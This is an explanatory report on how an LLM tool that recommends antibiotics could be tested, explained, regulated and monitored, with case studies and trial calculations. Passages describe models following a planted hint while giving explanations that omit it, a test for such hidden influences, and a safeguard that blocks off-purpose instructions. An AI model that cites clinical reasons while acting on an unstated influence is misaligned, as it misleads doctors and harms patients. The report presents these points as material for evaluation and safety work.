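| Ordinary model with explanations | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points |
| Biased model with explanations | −9.1 points |

The explanations often highlighted irrelevant parts of the image, which should have exposed the biased model. However, they recovered only 2.3 points of the lost accuracy (confidence interval from 2.7 points worse to 7.2 points better). A modest benefit is possible, but the explanations did not undo most of the harm.

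Written reasons might work better than coloured patches on an X-ray, since a doctor can compare "poor kidney function" with the laboratory result, but they might also work worse, because fluent text can make a bad recommendation more persuasive. The maker of the antibiotic tool could test this by giving doctors a mix of good and bad recommendations and showing explanations to a randomly chosen half of them. It should count both the bad recommendations each group accepts and the good ones each group rejects, because explanations don't help if they make doctors suspicious of every recommendation.

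### What regulators ask makers to tell users

The FDA, Health Canada and the MHRA agreed on transparency principles in June 2024, published in Britain as the MHRA's *Transparency for machine learning-enabled medical devices* (2024). The principles define transparency as how clearly a maker communicates appropriate information about a device, including its intended use, development, performance and, when available, its logic. "Logic" means how the device reached an output, and "explainability" means how well a person can understand that logic.

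The principles present this as good practice and recommend sharing the logic when it is "available and easily understood". A maker that can't explain its model can still follow much of the rest by describing the test data, known failures, confidence intervals and which patients are poorly represented in the data. For the antibiotic tool, a statement that testing included only 12 pregnant women could be more useful than a paragraph of reasoning about one of them.

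The EU's Medical Device Regulation (MDR) is binding, but it was not written with LLM explanations in mind. Annex I requires instructions for use that cover topics including the device's intended purpose, expected clinical benefits, performance, remaining risks and warnings. It has no general requirement that a device explain each output. Even if a device displays a well-written explanation, the manufacturer still needs clinical evidence for its performance claims.

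British law contains even less on the subject. The MHRA found that the Medical Devices Regulations 2002 do not address explainability or transparency as such. BS/AAMI 34971, a standard on managing the risks of machine learning, accepts that some systems cannot be fully explained. Under the standard, makers of such systems should justify the lack of explanation and reduce the risks in other ways.

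### The EU AI Act and its timetable

The AI Act will add more specific duties. It treats an AI product as high-risk if it is a medical device that needs a notified body's assessment, as the antibiotic tool would in Class IIa or above.

Article 13 requires makers to design high-risk systems so that the organisations using them can interpret the output and use it appropriately. The instructions must state the system's accuracy, limitations and foreseeable risks and, where applicable, include information that helps explain its output. Article 14 requires that the people overseeing the system be able to understand its limits, stay alert to automation bias, interpret its output correctly, and override or stop it.

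Both articles mainly concern informing and equipping the user. Article 15 sets separate accuracy requirements, so a maker could not argue that clear reasons make up for a high error rate.

The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed these duties for medical devices by a year, to 2 August 2028. If the antibiotic tool goes on sale before then, it will generally have to meet them only after a significant design change. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change, which could matter for sales to public hospitals. The Commission must publish guidelines by August 2027 on avoiding duplication between the AI Act and product laws such as the MDR.

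The rules could change again before 2028. In December 2025 the Commission proposed removing medical devices from most of the AI Act's direct requirements. Parliament and the Council did not adopt the proposal in their May 2026 deal, according to Gleiss Lutz's *Healthcare and Life Sciences*. But Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* predicts that the revision of the MDR will become the main forum for settling how the two laws interact.

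Parliament's public health committee has approved its version of that revision, which largely keeps the Commission's proposal, according to RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*. The full Parliament is due to vote in December 2026, according to Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* (2026). A maker planning for 2028 should therefore prepare for Articles 13 and 14 but expect the details to change.

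### Should an opaque tool be acceptable?

Supporters of opaque but well-tested tools can cite the MHRA, which notes that many devices already in use, including some in high-risk settings, are not fully explainable. Doctors also prescribe some drugs without knowing exactly how they work, because trials have shown that patients benefit. Academics at the Airlock workshop reported that some users are similarly content to adopt AI based on its performance. On this view, requiring an explanation could keep an accurate tool from patients, and the explanation may be misleading anyway.

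Opponents reply that a test covers only the patients and conditions it includes. If the antibiotic tool is opaque and starts failing after the laboratory changes how it reports cultures, doctors have few clues about why. Workshop participants also said that regulators find it harder to predict failures when they don't understand an algorithm, and that transparent systems make it easier to determine who is responsible for a bad outcome.

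Whether accurate models need to be opaque is also disputed. Earlier MHRA work called it a "myth" that a model must give up accuracy to be interpretable, and noted that many explanation methods add another complicated layer without showing how the model works. This is a fair warning against choosing an LLM by default, since a few dozen fixed rules might be enough to choose antibiotics from structured laboratory results. But OncoFlow's rules failed on free-text reports, so for some tasks a simple model is not a realistic alternative.

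Accepting an opaque tool is easier to justify when its errors are easy to detect and the test patients closely resemble future ones. It is harder to justify for rare conditions, because even a large test may include only a handful of cases. In both situations, a displayed explanation adds little if nobody has tested whether it reflects how the tool reached its output, and an assessor should not accept weaker performance evidence because of it.

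### Testing the antibiotic tool's explanations

The maker can avoid some problems by using ordinary software, instead of the LLM, to copy the kidney result, culture and allergies from the record and display the guideline passage word for word. The LLM then can't invent a value in that part of the screen, although the software may still retrieve the wrong passage.

If the maker keeps the paragraph of reasoning, the specification should list that paragraph as an intended output, so that it is tested along with the drug and dose. Suppose the tool cites poor kidney function as its reason for avoiding nitrofurantoin in 80 test records, and specialists confirm that nothing else rules out the drug. The maker then changes only the creatinine result, to a normal one, which makes nitrofurantoin the guideline's preferred choice. If the tool switches to nitrofurantoin in 68 of the 80 records, the test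 supports the stated reason in 85% of cases. In the other 12, something else led the tool to avoid the drug.

The maker should also look for influences that the explanation leaves out. For example, it could select 200 patient records for which trimethoprim is a poor choice and add a note to each saying that the patient's son thinks the drug works best. Before adding the note, it should run the tool twice on the original records to see how often the recommendation changes when the record doesn't. Suppose one recommendation changes to trimethoprim between the identical runs, and 14 do after the note is added. If only four of those 14 explanations mention the son, then in ten of the 200 cases, or 5%, a doctor would see clinical reasons for a drug that the tool probably chose because of the son's opinion.

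A 5% rate would be a reason to fix the tool, for example by removing such notes from its input, and then to repeat the test with new records. Instructing the tool to mention every influence would be a weaker remedy. In Afolabi and colleagues' experiment, Claude acknowledged the wrong hint far more often than the other models but still followed it 80% of the time.

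## Confirming performance with patients and clinicians

The maker can do most of the testing described so far outside patient care, using stored records and a few specialists. This testing misses much of what can go wrong on a ward. A kidney result may arrive an hour after the doctor needed it, or a tired doctor may accept a dose that a grader would have rejected. In its 2026 discussion paper, the FDA therefore considers a second stage of testing after benchmarks, which it calls clinical confirmation.

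### The FDA's five approaches

Innolitics lists the paper's five approaches in order of increasing rigour and patient exposure to the device. The table applies them to the antibiotic tool.

| Approach | What happens | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Retrospective evaluation | The maker runs the tool on past patients' records | Whether the tool copes with real, untidy records |
| Shadow deployment | The tool runs on live data, but the doctors treating the patients can't see its output | Whether it has the information it needs when the doctor has to decide |
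| Standardised patients | Trained actors play patients | What people do with the tool's advice |
| Clinician adjudication | Clinicians judge the tool's output on real cases | Whether the advice suits patients who don't follow a script |
| Prospective study | Doctors treat patients with the tool, and researchers record what happens | Whether care improves |

The FDA would not expect a prospective study for every device, and Arnold & Porter reports that the agency asks how makers should choose and justify an approach. Lenz considers the five methods reasonable and says all have precedents with other types of device. Covington reads the paper as a sign that generative AI devices will not get a separate standard of evidence.

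The main risk in a retrospective evaluation is that an old record contains information the doctor did not have when making the decision. For example, a urine culture usually takes a day or more, so doctors often choose the first antibiotic without it. If the maker gives the tool the complete record, the tool can use the culture result, which shows which drugs the bacteria resisted. The maker has to remove all information that became available after the decision. This can be hard because some laboratory systems label a result with the time staff took the sample instead of the time the result became available.

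Past records may also include too few patients of some kinds, such as pregnant women with kidney disease. The FDA might let makers add synthetic cases to fill these gaps. According to WSGR, the agency asks how makers should account for the differences between synthetic and real data.

Shadow deployment removes the problem of hindsight because patients' outcomes are still unknown when the tool makes its recommendations. It also tests the current version of the tool on current patients, with the hospital's current resistance patterns and real data connections. Nobody can act on the recommendations, so a bad one can't harm a patient, but this creates an ethical problem if the tool detects a severe allergy that the doctor has missed. The study needs a rule, agreed in advance, for when someone watching the output should alert the ward.

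Neither approach shows how people respond to the tool. Actors can show this for a chatbot that talks to patients, for example by mentioning a penicillin allergy only if the chatbot prompts them for it. The antibiotic tool reads the patient's record, so a simulated ward round would be more useful. Doctors would see an actor and a prepared record, and researchers would sometimes make the tool recommend a dangerous drug, which they could not ethically do with real patients. But doctors who know someone is watching them will probably check more carefully than usual.

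Software would be cheaper than actors, and WSGR reports that the FDA raises the possibility of using virtual patient avatars. In the Oxford study, however, simulated patients were a poor substitute for real people.

Clinician adjudication is a way of grading a tool's output, so it works well with the other approaches. For example, infection specialists could grade the recommendations from a shadow deployment two days later, when the culture result is available. Having that result would have given the tool an unfair advantage, but it helps the graders work out whether the recommended drug would have killed the bacteria.

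Even perfect adjudication can't show whether patients receive better treatment, because doctors may ignore the tool or follow it at the wrong time. Showing this requires a prospective study, preferably one that randomly assigns some doctors or wards to work without the tool. The FDA suggests that the fair comparison may be what would happen without the device, which WSGR says could include delayed specialist review or no intervention. For a patient admitted at night, the comparison might be a ward doctor's best guess until a microbiologist arrives in the morning.

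The order of the five approaches is only a rough guide to the strength of the evidence. A prospective study of 30 patients would provide less information about a 2% serious error rate than a careful review of 600 past records.

### What TORTUS found in live use

The AI Airlock's work on TORTUS, which writes clinical notes from consultations, shows what shadow deployment can add. The company tested two safeguards. The Context Guardrail checks extra text a clinician types into a box beside the consultation and blocks instructions outside the product's purpose. The Shell checks the draft note against the transcript and that extra text, then removes or rewrites statements that neither source supports.

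TORTUS tested the safeguards on 100 simulated consultations and then on 580 real ones. It built a shadow system to rerun the real consultations with each combination of safeguards, without storing patients' data or changing the notes clinicians received.

To measure how often notes drifted from documentation into clinical decision-making, the company split each note into chunks and picked out those that the consultation didn't support. It then used GPT-5.2 to assess whether each unsupported chunk could affect a diagnosis, a prescription or another clinical decision. A note counted as showing drift if it had at least one chunk that could. The table combines results from the case study that the MHRA published in July 2026.

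| Safeguards switched on | Simulated notes with drift | Real notes with drift | Average share of chunks with drift in real notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 56% | 39% | 2.9% |
| Context Guardrail | 42% | 30% | 2.8% |
| The Shell | 13% | 17% | 1.1% |
| Both | 10% | 20% | 1.2% |

The drop from 39% to 20% in real notes seems to come from the Shell, which did slightly better alone than with the Context Guardrail. In the company's statistical analysis, the Shell had a clear effect in real consultations, but the Context Guardrail did not (p = 0.36).

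This seems to conflict with the drop from 39% to 30% when only the Context Guardrail was on, but the analysis used the share of chunks in each note, which barely changed. Clinicians typed something into the box in only 87 of the 580 consultations, so the guardrail had nothing to check in the other 85%. Much of the apparent improvement may come from an LLM writing a slightly different note on each run.

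The guardrail did better offline because the company had added text to every simulated consultation, including requests for a diagnosis and treatment plan. Clinicians seem to make such requests rarely, but the live test was too small to rule out occasional misuse. If one in a hundred uses of the box were an attempt to use the product outside its purpose, there would be a 42% chance of seeing none in 87 uses (0.99⁸⁷).

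The 39% figure does not measure how many notes were dangerous. For example, GPT-5.2 flagged a line advising the patient to seek help if symptoms got worse, which the clinician had not said. The notes were also drafts that clinicians have to review before adding them to the record, and the test did not measure how many of the unsupported statements they would have caught.

An assessor would question some of the case study's numbers because they contradict each other. With both safeguards on, the case study reports drift of any kind in 10% of simulated notes, but drift in the "other" category alone in 12%.

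The maker of the antibiotic tool should measure how often a hazard occurs in live use, as well as whether a safeguard works against it. A filter that blocks 99% of manipulative instructions may be worth having, but it will do little for patients if the common problem is a missing kidney result.

### UpDoc: cleared without a clinical study

A maker might cite UpDoc, which the FDA cleared on 23 December 2025, to argue that its own tool needs no clinical testing. UpDoc helps adults with type 2 diabetes adjust their insulin. A clinician enters a plan for each patient, including the type of insulin, the starting and maximum doses, the blood glucose target and the rule for changing the dose. The patient reports glucose readings, meals and symptoms by typing, or by talking to a conversational agent. Software then applies the clinician's rule to calculate the next dose, and limits changes to 20%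 up or down unless the clinician sets another limit.

FDA cleared UpDoc through the 510(k) route as substantially equivalent to d-Nav, an older insulin dose calculator. FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* lists clinical studies as "Not applicable." In its summary, attached to the clearance letter from FDA (2025), the company states, "No clinical testing was performed." The evidence consisted of software and cybersecurity testing, a risk analysis, and usability studies in which patients and clinicians carried out the critical tasks.

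Press accounts of a supporting trial therefore need checking. In 2023, Stanford researchers published a randomised trial of a voice-based insulin assistant with 32 patients. The trial may be relevant to the general idea, but neither summary lists it as evidence for the clearance.

The lack of a clinical study is easier to defend because the conversational agent does not choose the dose. It also does not have to interpret symptoms that the plan doesn't cover, because the system locks when a patient reports one and tells the patient to seek medical attention. Neither summary mentions a language model.

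Errors in the conversation can still cause harm. If the agent records a spoken glucose reading of "one fifteen" as "one fifty", the fixed rule will correctly calculate a dose from the wrong number, and too much insulin can be dangerous. The FDA found the software testing acceptable, but the public summaries give no figure for how often the agent misunderstood a patient.

The FDA also agreed to a plan for future changes. The FDA's summary refers to six categories of change, but both it and the company's summary list five. The company may, for example, add new insulin products, support other languages and connect new sources of glucose data without another 510(k). Every change must pass all automated tests and keep the dosing rules deterministic, meaning that the same inputs always give the same dose. Imported readings must match manually entered ones exactly.

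Such strict pass marks are possible because each test has one right answer. The maker of the antibiotic tool could move closer to this design by using the LLM only to extract facts from the record and using fixed rules to select the drug. It could then argue that similar evidence is enough, if it found a comparable device already on the market.

### IDx-DR and Sepsis ImmunoScore

Two older De Novo files show what the FDA has accepted when an AI model's own output was the clinical judgement. Neither product uses an LLM.

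IDx-DR, authorised in April 2018, examines photographs of the eye for diabetic retinopathy (retinal damage caused by diabetes) and gives a result without a specialist reading the images. Michael Abràmoff, the company's founder, and colleagues published the main trial that year. They recruited 900 people with diabetes and no known retinopathy at ten US primary care sites. Clinic staff with no experience of photographing eyes took the pictures after a short training course, as they would in ordinary use. An independent reading centre set the reference standard from more detailed images.

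The trial had pass marks of 85% for sensitivity (the share of people with the disease whom the device detects) and 82.5% for specificity (the share of people without it whom the device clears). The researchers could analyse 819 participants:

| | Device correct | Device wrong | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than mild retinopathy | 173 | 25 | 87.4% |
| No more than mild retinopathy | 556 | 65 | 89.5% |

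After adjusting for how they recruited participants, the researchers reported a sensitivity of 87.2% and a specificity of 90.7%. The device passed on both measures, but the 95% confidence interval for sensitivity extended down to 81.8%, so the true sensitivity could be a little below the pass mark. The 81 people left out of the analysis also matter, because a device may do worse on eyes that are hard to photograph.

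The trial's main strength is that it tested the device with the people who would use it, but it did not measure whether patients kept more of their sight.

Sepsis ImmunoScore estimates the risk that a hospital patient has sepsis or will develop it within 24 hours. MedTech Dive reports that the tool uses 22 measurements, such as blood pressure and white blood cell count. The FDA authorised it on 2 April 2024 as a Class II device.

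The pass mark was an AUROC above 0.75. The AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Innolitics' *Sepsis ImmunoScore* reports an AUROC of 0.81 in 746 patients at three independent hospitals, with a confidence interval from 0.76 to 0.86, which is entirely above the pass mark.

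Three physicians judged which patients had sepsis, and the AUROC of 0.81 is based on their majority view. It rose to 0.84 under a unanimous standard, as one would expect if the cases that doctors agree on are also easier for software. The difference shows how much the choice of reference standard can affect a result.

An AUROC does not tell a doctor what to make of one patient's score. Bhargava, López-Espina and colleagues, in *FDA-authorized AI/ML tool for sepsis prediction*, give a likelihood ratio for each of the device's four risk categories, from 0.1 for low risk to 8.3 for very high risk. Suppose 20% of the patients whom doctors suspect of sepsis really have it. The odds are 20 to 80, or 0.25. For a patient in the very high category:

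0.25 × 8.3 ≈ 2.08, which is a probability of 2.08 ÷ 3.08 ≈ 67%

For a patient in the low category, the odds fall to 0.025 and the probability to about 2%, and these differences are useful. Bhargava and colleagues also found that 18.2% of the very high group died in hospital, compared with none of the low group. This shows that the score identifies very sick patients, but it doesn't show that displaying the score helps them survive.

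| | UpDoc | IDx-DR | Sepsis ImmunoScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| US route | 510(k) | De Novo | De Novo |
| What produces the clinical output | Fixed rules that a clinician sets | AI that analyses images | AI that combines patient measurements |
| Main clinical evidence | None | Prospective trial with 900 participants | Validation study with 746 patients |
| Pass mark for clinical accuracy | None | 85% sensitivity and 82.5% specificity | AUROC above 0.75 |

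The antibiotic tool is closer to IDx-DR and ImmunoScore than to UpDoc, so its maker should expect to provide evidence from real patients. The makers of IDx-DR and ImmunoScore did not have to prove that patients did better with their devices, but the antibiotic tool goes further than either device because it recommends a treatment.

### Clinical evaluation in the EU

Article 61 of the MDR requires a clinical evaluation for devices of every class. The maker plans the evaluation, gathers the clinical data, appraises their quality and writes a report, which it must keep updating after the device goes on sale. The evaluation must consider both favourable and unfavourable data, as well as the alternatives already available to patients.

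The data can come from studies of the device or of another device that the maker shows to be equivalent. For software, equivalence includes having a similar algorithm, so an LLM tool built on a different foundation model would be hard to call equivalent. The maker also needs enough access to the other device's data to justify the claim, and a competitor has little reason to share them.

Implantable and Class III devices generally need a clinical investigation (a study in human subjects), but devices in lower classes do not automatically need one. Article 61(10) lets a maker rely on non-clinical testing alone if it can justify why clinical data are not appropriate, given the device's risks, its intended performance and the maker's claims. A maker might be able to justify this for software that reformats laboratory results, but it would be difficult for the antibiotic tool, whose main claim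 is about how to treat patients.

Article 61 does not say which study design is enough for a Class IIa or IIb decision-support tool, so much depends on what the notified body will accept. The obvious way to find out would be to examine an LLM tool that has already passed. One candidate is Prof. Valmed, a German product that answers health professionals' questions by searching a collection of vetted medical documents and writing a reply with an LLM. Its maker, Validated Medical Information, announced in 2025 that it had received a CE certificate in Class IIb.

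Outsiders can read the company's description of the product and find its risk class, but they learn little about the evidence this way. The MDR requires a public summary of safety and clinical performance only for implantable and Class III devices. Makers do not have to publish the clinical evaluation report for a Class IIb product, and the notified body's assessment of it is also confidential. Another maker therefore can't look up how many cases the company tested, what error rate the notified body accepted or whether doctors used the tool with patients.

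Anyone can at least find out that UpDoc had no clinical study. Prof. Valmed's certificate shows that an LLM decision-support tool can be certified in the EU, but not what standard the next applicant must meet. The maker of the antibiotic tool would have to ask its own notified body, preferably before paying for a trial.

### How many authorised devices had clinical testing

The most recent count covers the 1,357 AI devices that the FDA had authorised by 5 December 2025. Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, found links to registered trials for only 34 of them, or 2.5%. Of those 34, twelve had posted results, and three had trials whose main measure was an outcome that patients would notice, such as death, serious illness or quality of life.

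Some of the other 1,323 devices may also have had clinical testing, because the researchers counted only registered trials, and makers often test AI devices on stored images or records without registering the study. An earlier review, which Hayes (2025) described in *Study*, found that 505 of 903 devices, or 55.9%, had a clinical performance study when the FDA cleared them. The two results are compatible because the earlier review included much weaker kinds of study.

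*FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence Medical Devices in Orthopaedic Surgery* found that 8.6% of devices reported a formal clinical trial, 68.6% a retrospective analysis and 22.8% no clinical testing. It would therefore be accurate to say that more than three-quarters of the devices had clinical evidence, even though fewer than one in ten reported a trial.

Many of the studies were also small. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* reviewed 691 devices and found a sample size for only 323 of them, with a median of 300. If 10% of 300 patients have the disease, the estimate of sensitivity depends on 30 people. A device that detected 27 of them would have a sensitivity of 90%, with a confidence interval from about 73% to 98%.

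### Is that too few?

Abulibdeh and colleagues argue that the 510(k) route lets gaps in evidence pass from one generation of devices to the next, because a new device can be cleared as equivalent to an old one that nobody tested rigorously. Insurers may pay for a cleared device whether or not it helps patients, so a company has little financial reason to run a trial. They also cite an analysis of 950 AI devices in which 6% were associated with recalls, nearly half of them within a year of clearance.

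The best-known example from critics who say FDA review is too lenient is the Epic Sepsis Model. It missed 67% of patients with sepsis while generating alerts for 18% of all hospital patients. That was a serious failure, but the model had not gone through FDA review, so it is better evidence for reviewing such software than for the critics' claim.

The law, however, does not require a trial for most of these devices. A 2024 study's first author told MedTech Dive that many AI devices "legally did not need" clinical validation data, though he argued that the lack of it could slow adoption. Abulibdeh and colleagues acknowledge that a product may be out of date by the time its trial ends. Their count included no comparison group of devices without AI, so it can't show whether AI devices are tested less than others.

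Whether a device needs a trial should depend on what it does. If software measures heart volume on a scan, and doctors already know how to use that measurement, showing that the software is accurate may be enough. A trial of whether patients live longer would mostly test the treatments that follow. Over three-quarters of the devices are for radiology, so three out of 1,357 is therefore less alarming than it sounds.

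The case for trials is much stronger for software that recommends treatment, because its benefit depends on whether doctors follow good advice and reject bad advice. Only three of the 34 registered trials concerned treatment, so the maker of a tool like the antibiotic one has little experience to draw on. That is a reason for it to do more than the average AI device company has done.

### A study for the antibiotic tool

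If the maker limits the tool to stable adults and a doctor confirms every prescription, the most convincing plan would be a shadow deployment with specialist adjudication, a simulation with planted errors and then a randomised trial that measures prescribing. A retrospective evaluation should come first, because it costs little and will expose faults the maker can fix before involving a ward.

The hospital in the earlier example treats 10,000 such patients a year, or about 27 a day, so the maker could collect in less than two weeks the 313 cases it needs for a 2% limit on serious errors. An eight-week shadow deployment would be better because it would cover about 1,500 patients and include several weekends and at least one change of staff. Specialists would grade 313 randomly chosen recommendations once the cultures were back, and the tool would pass with no more than two serious errors.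 They could also look at cases where the tool and the doctor disagreed, but those should not count towards the pass mark because they are not a random sample.

The simulation would test whether doctors catch the tool's errors, since the design depends on them to do so. Suppose 40 doctors each work through ten cases, and the tool makes a dangerous recommendation in two of them. If the doctors accept 24 of those 80 recommendations, or 30%, and the tool makes dangerous recommendations in 0.5% of real cases, then about 0.15% of patients would receive a dangerous prescription because of the tool. In this hospital, that is 15 people a year. The true number could be higher, because doctors who see two bad recommendations in ten cases will soon become suspicious, while on a real ward they might see one in two hundred.

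The FDA might accept accuracy results without a randomised trial, given the ImmunoScore precedent. But ImmunoScore estimates a risk that doctors weigh alongside other findings, whereas the antibiotic tool names a drug and a dose. The simulation uses artificial cases and includes far too many errors, so it can't show whether the tool improves prescribing overall.

The trial should randomise wards. If the maker randomised individual patients, a doctor could learn from the tool and apply the lesson to a patient in the comparison group, which would hide some of the benefit. The main outcome would be the share of patients whose first prescription was suitable, as judged by specialists who did not know which wards had the tool. Staff on the comparison wards would work as usual, including any calls to a microbiologist.

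Suppose prescribing is suitable for 82% of patients now and the maker hopes to reach 88%. With the usual 5% significance level, a trial that randomised patients individually would need about 550 in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. Patients on the same ward tend to have the same doctors, so each extra patient from a ward adds less information than a patient from a new one. Researchers allow for this by multiplying the sample size by:

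1 + (patients per ward − 1) × intraclass correlation

The intraclass correlation is the share of the variation in prescribing due to differences between wards. If it is 0.01 and each ward contributes 100 patients, the multiplier is 1.99, and the trial needs about 1,100 patients in each group, or 22 wards in all. That probably requires several hospitals, each with its own guideline loaded into the tool, which would also show whether the product works outside where the maker developed it. The maker should first estimate the correlation from past records, because a value of 0.05 would triple the size of the trial.

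Measuring deaths instead would make the trial impractical. If 2% of these patients die and the tool could reduce that to 1.5%, the trial would need about 10,800 patients in each group, even before allowing for differences between wards. Abulibdeh and colleagues propose outcome trials of at least 2,000 patients for devices already on sale, but that minimum would be far too small to detect such a change. Suitable prescribing is a reasonable substitute because doctors already have good evidence that effective antibiotics help patients with urinary infections. The researchers should still record deaths, allergic reactions, kidney injury and return visits, in case the tool causes unexpected harm.

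The choice would be different for a version that covers suspected sepsis. A wrong or late antibiotic can kill these patients, so an improvement in prescribing alone would be less reassuring. Deaths are also much more common, so measuring survival would be feasible. If 20% of patients die and the maker hopes to reduce that to 16%, the trial would need about 1,450 patients in each group before the adjustment for wards.

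## Monitoring the tool and controlling changes

Suppose the ward trial succeeds and the antibiotic tool goes on sale. The trial tested one version of the software, used by doctors who were new to it, on the patients those hospitals treated that year. All of this will change, so the maker has to keep checking that the results still apply.

### How the evidence goes out of date

If resistance to nitrofurantoin spreads in the area, the tool's advice will work less often, but the software's behaviour will look normal because the tool will still give the same advice for the same kinds of record.

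The mix of patients can also change from week to week. Octopath, an AI Airlock product that looks for cancer in tissue slides, had a sensitivity of about 91%, but this varied notably by week, which the MHRA's second-phase report attributes to a shifting patient population. Some variation is unavoidable, because in a week with 50 cancers, a device with a true sensitivity of 91% could score anywhere from about 83% to 99% by chance.

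The foundation model can change even if the product's maker does nothing. Hall Render notes that the model may determine which questions a product refuses, how it formats its output and which version is running, while the maker has limited access to information about the model. A new version might refuse to advise on pregnant patients, or write "0.1 g" where the old one wrote "100 mg" and cause errors in the software that reads the dose.

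Britain's National Commission similarly said that current regulatory approaches mostly suit products that are "easier to reliably assess at a single point in time", according to HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility*.

### Do users stop checking?

How doctors use the tool also changes. A doctor who checked every recommendation during the trial may check one in ten a year later, and the tool's safety depends partly on those checks.

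In the AI Airlock pilot, the company Newton's Tree tested FAMOS (Federated AI Monitoring Service) in Leeds and Glasgow. FAMOS tracks AI products after hospitals start using them. One measure was how often the staff reading the images agreed with the AI. In Glasgow, agreement rose over time.

Automation bias could produce that pattern, but so could readers learning from a good tool. The readers also differed in experience and worked different shifts, which alone rules out a firm conclusion. For example, senior staff on day shifts might agree with an AI 95% of the time and junior staff on night shifts 80% of the time. If the senior staff's share of the images rose from a third in the first month to four-fifths in the sixth, overall agreement would rise from 85% to 92% without anyone changing their behaviour.

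Comparing the same readers on the same shifts would fix that problem, but the maker would still need to know whether the AI was right. The most useful figure is how often users accept wrong advice. If 10% of the antibiotic tool's recommendations are unsuitable, it would make about 83 unsuitable recommendations a month at a hospital with 10,000 patients a year, enough to see whether doctors accept more of them over time. Serious errors are too rare to track this way, since a rate of 0.5% would mean only about four a month.

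Participants in the Airlock's second phase suggested indirect signs, such as how long users spend reviewing an output and how much they edit it. These are easy to record, but a doctor may also review faster because they have had more practice.

### Which changes need permission

In the US, a maker normally needs a new 510(k) for a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness, or for a major change in its intended use. A predetermined change control plan (PCCP) lets the maker agree on some changes with the FDA in advance. Covington notes that the FDA accepted the first plans as early as 2020, several years before Congress authorised them. The FDA finalised its guidance on plans for AI devices in December 2024.

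In a plan under that guidance, the maker describes each change it intends to make, explains how it will develop, test and introduce the change, and assesses the benefits and risks. If the FDA authorises the device with the plan, the maker can later make those changes without another submission, provided it follows the plan and the results meet the acceptance criteria. It must hold back any change that fails its tests, and any change outside the plan remains subject to the ordinary rules.

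For the antibiotic tool, a plan could reasonably cover new editions of the hospital's guideline, a new laboratory data format and newer versions of the same foundation model. It should not cover pneumonia or children, because adding either would change the intended use. UpDoc's plan is a precedent for the format, but its exact pass marks would not suit a tool that writes free text.

A change can be important even if it alters little or no code. The Airlock project for DeepX AI, a product that helps triage possible skin cancers, explored whether a plan could allow staged reductions in how often clinicians confirm its outputs. The model could stay the same while the product lost one of its main safeguards. If the antibiotic tool's maker removed the doctor's confirmation, the tool would be much riskier even though its accuracy hadn't changed.

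The EU's MDR has no general equivalent of a PCCP. Makers must tell their notified body about planned substantial changes to their quality system or the range of devices it covers. The notified body must approve any change to a Class III device that could affect safety or performance. Notified bodies' contracts must also require makers to report changes to a device's approved design, intended purpose or claims, so the maker of a Class IIa or IIb antibiotic tool should ask its notified body before replacing the foundation model. The AI Act comes closer to the American approach. Once its duties apply to medical devices, changes to a system that keeps learning after sale will not count as substantial modifications if the maker planned and documented them at the first assessment.

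Great Britain has had guiding principles on predetermined change control plans (PCCPs) since 2023, when the MHRA published them jointly with the FDA and Health Canada. Under these principles, a plan should be focused, based on risk and evidence, transparent, and designed for the product's whole life. But the principles cannot exempt manufacturers from the law, and the 2002 Regulations contain no scheme for PCCPs. Manufacturers and approved bodies still decide case by case whether a change is significant, relying partly on old guidance on the EU directives.

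The draft amendments of 2026 would create a formal scheme under which, according to Latham & Watkins, a maker of medical software could set out future changes in a predetermined change control plan (PCCP). Hogan Lovells' *UK medical devices reform* says the scheme aims to streamline updates to regulated software. It would apply only to products that an approved body oversees, which excludes Class I. If the antibiotic tool stays in that class, its maker could replace the whole foundation model without outside approval, so a PCCP would give the maker no legal advantage.

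### The Safe Summarisation plan

NHS England's Safe Summarisation, which summarises patients' records when they leave hospital, developed one of the more detailed plans for an LLM product in the AI Airlock. It covered changes to:

- the prompt
- the reference data
- the foundation model
- the monitoring settings

Each kind of change had its own triggers and evidence requirements, was given a red, amber or green status, and needed human sign-off. Including changes to monitoring settings is sensible, because otherwise someone could clear an alarm by raising its threshold.

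The plan used the same measures to monitor the product and to approve changes to it, including hallucination rates, completeness, and whether the source supported each statement. It blocked any proposed change that missed a threshold. The maker of the antibiotic tool could copy this design, since it prevents a new version from going live with an error rate that would have triggered an alarm in the old one. But an error the measures miss can pass both checks. The Airlock's work on Safe Summarisation found that automated scores cannot replace calibration by clinicians, and that an LLM judge alone is not a sufficient safeguard.

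The plan could treat a foundation model change as major or minor depending partly on whether the new model comes from the same family and reasons in a similar way. Similarity is a reasonable basis for deciding how much to test at first, but not for skipping tests, because two versions with the same name can still recommend different doses.

### British surveillance duties

Since June 2025, the Medical Devices (Post-market Surveillance Requirements) (Amendment) (Great Britain) Regulations 2024 have placed stricter duties on manufacturers selling in Great Britain. These duties apply to every class of device, including Class I, so they are the main legal check on a self-certified antibiotic tool.

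The maker needs a surveillance plan that suits the device's risk, and must collect and assess information about the device throughout its life. The maker must also write reports at least every three years for Class I devices and more often for higher classes. It must report a serious incident to the MHRA within 15 days of learning about it, within 10 days if someone has died or their health has unexpectedly and seriously worsened, and within two days if there is a serious threat to public health. An incident can be serious because of the harm it could have caused, so the maker may still have to report a dangerous dose that a pharmacist catches.

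These rules work best when somebody notices an incident. If the antibiotic tool's rate of dangerous doses rises from 0.5% to 2% and doctors correct most of them, there may be very few reports. The MHRA acknowledges that its framework is based on the assumption that changes are discrete and detectable, and that makers are unclear about what to monitor, how often, and which signals matter. TORTUS, which certified its own note-writing product as Class I, says in the MHRA's case study report that no approved body oversees the surveillance of such products.

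The MHRA intends to focus the next phase of the Airlock, its third, on surveillance and on managing AI devices throughout their lives, according to the Health Research Authority's *Government response to AI in healthcare recommendations published* (2026).

### What the FDA may ask makers to monitor

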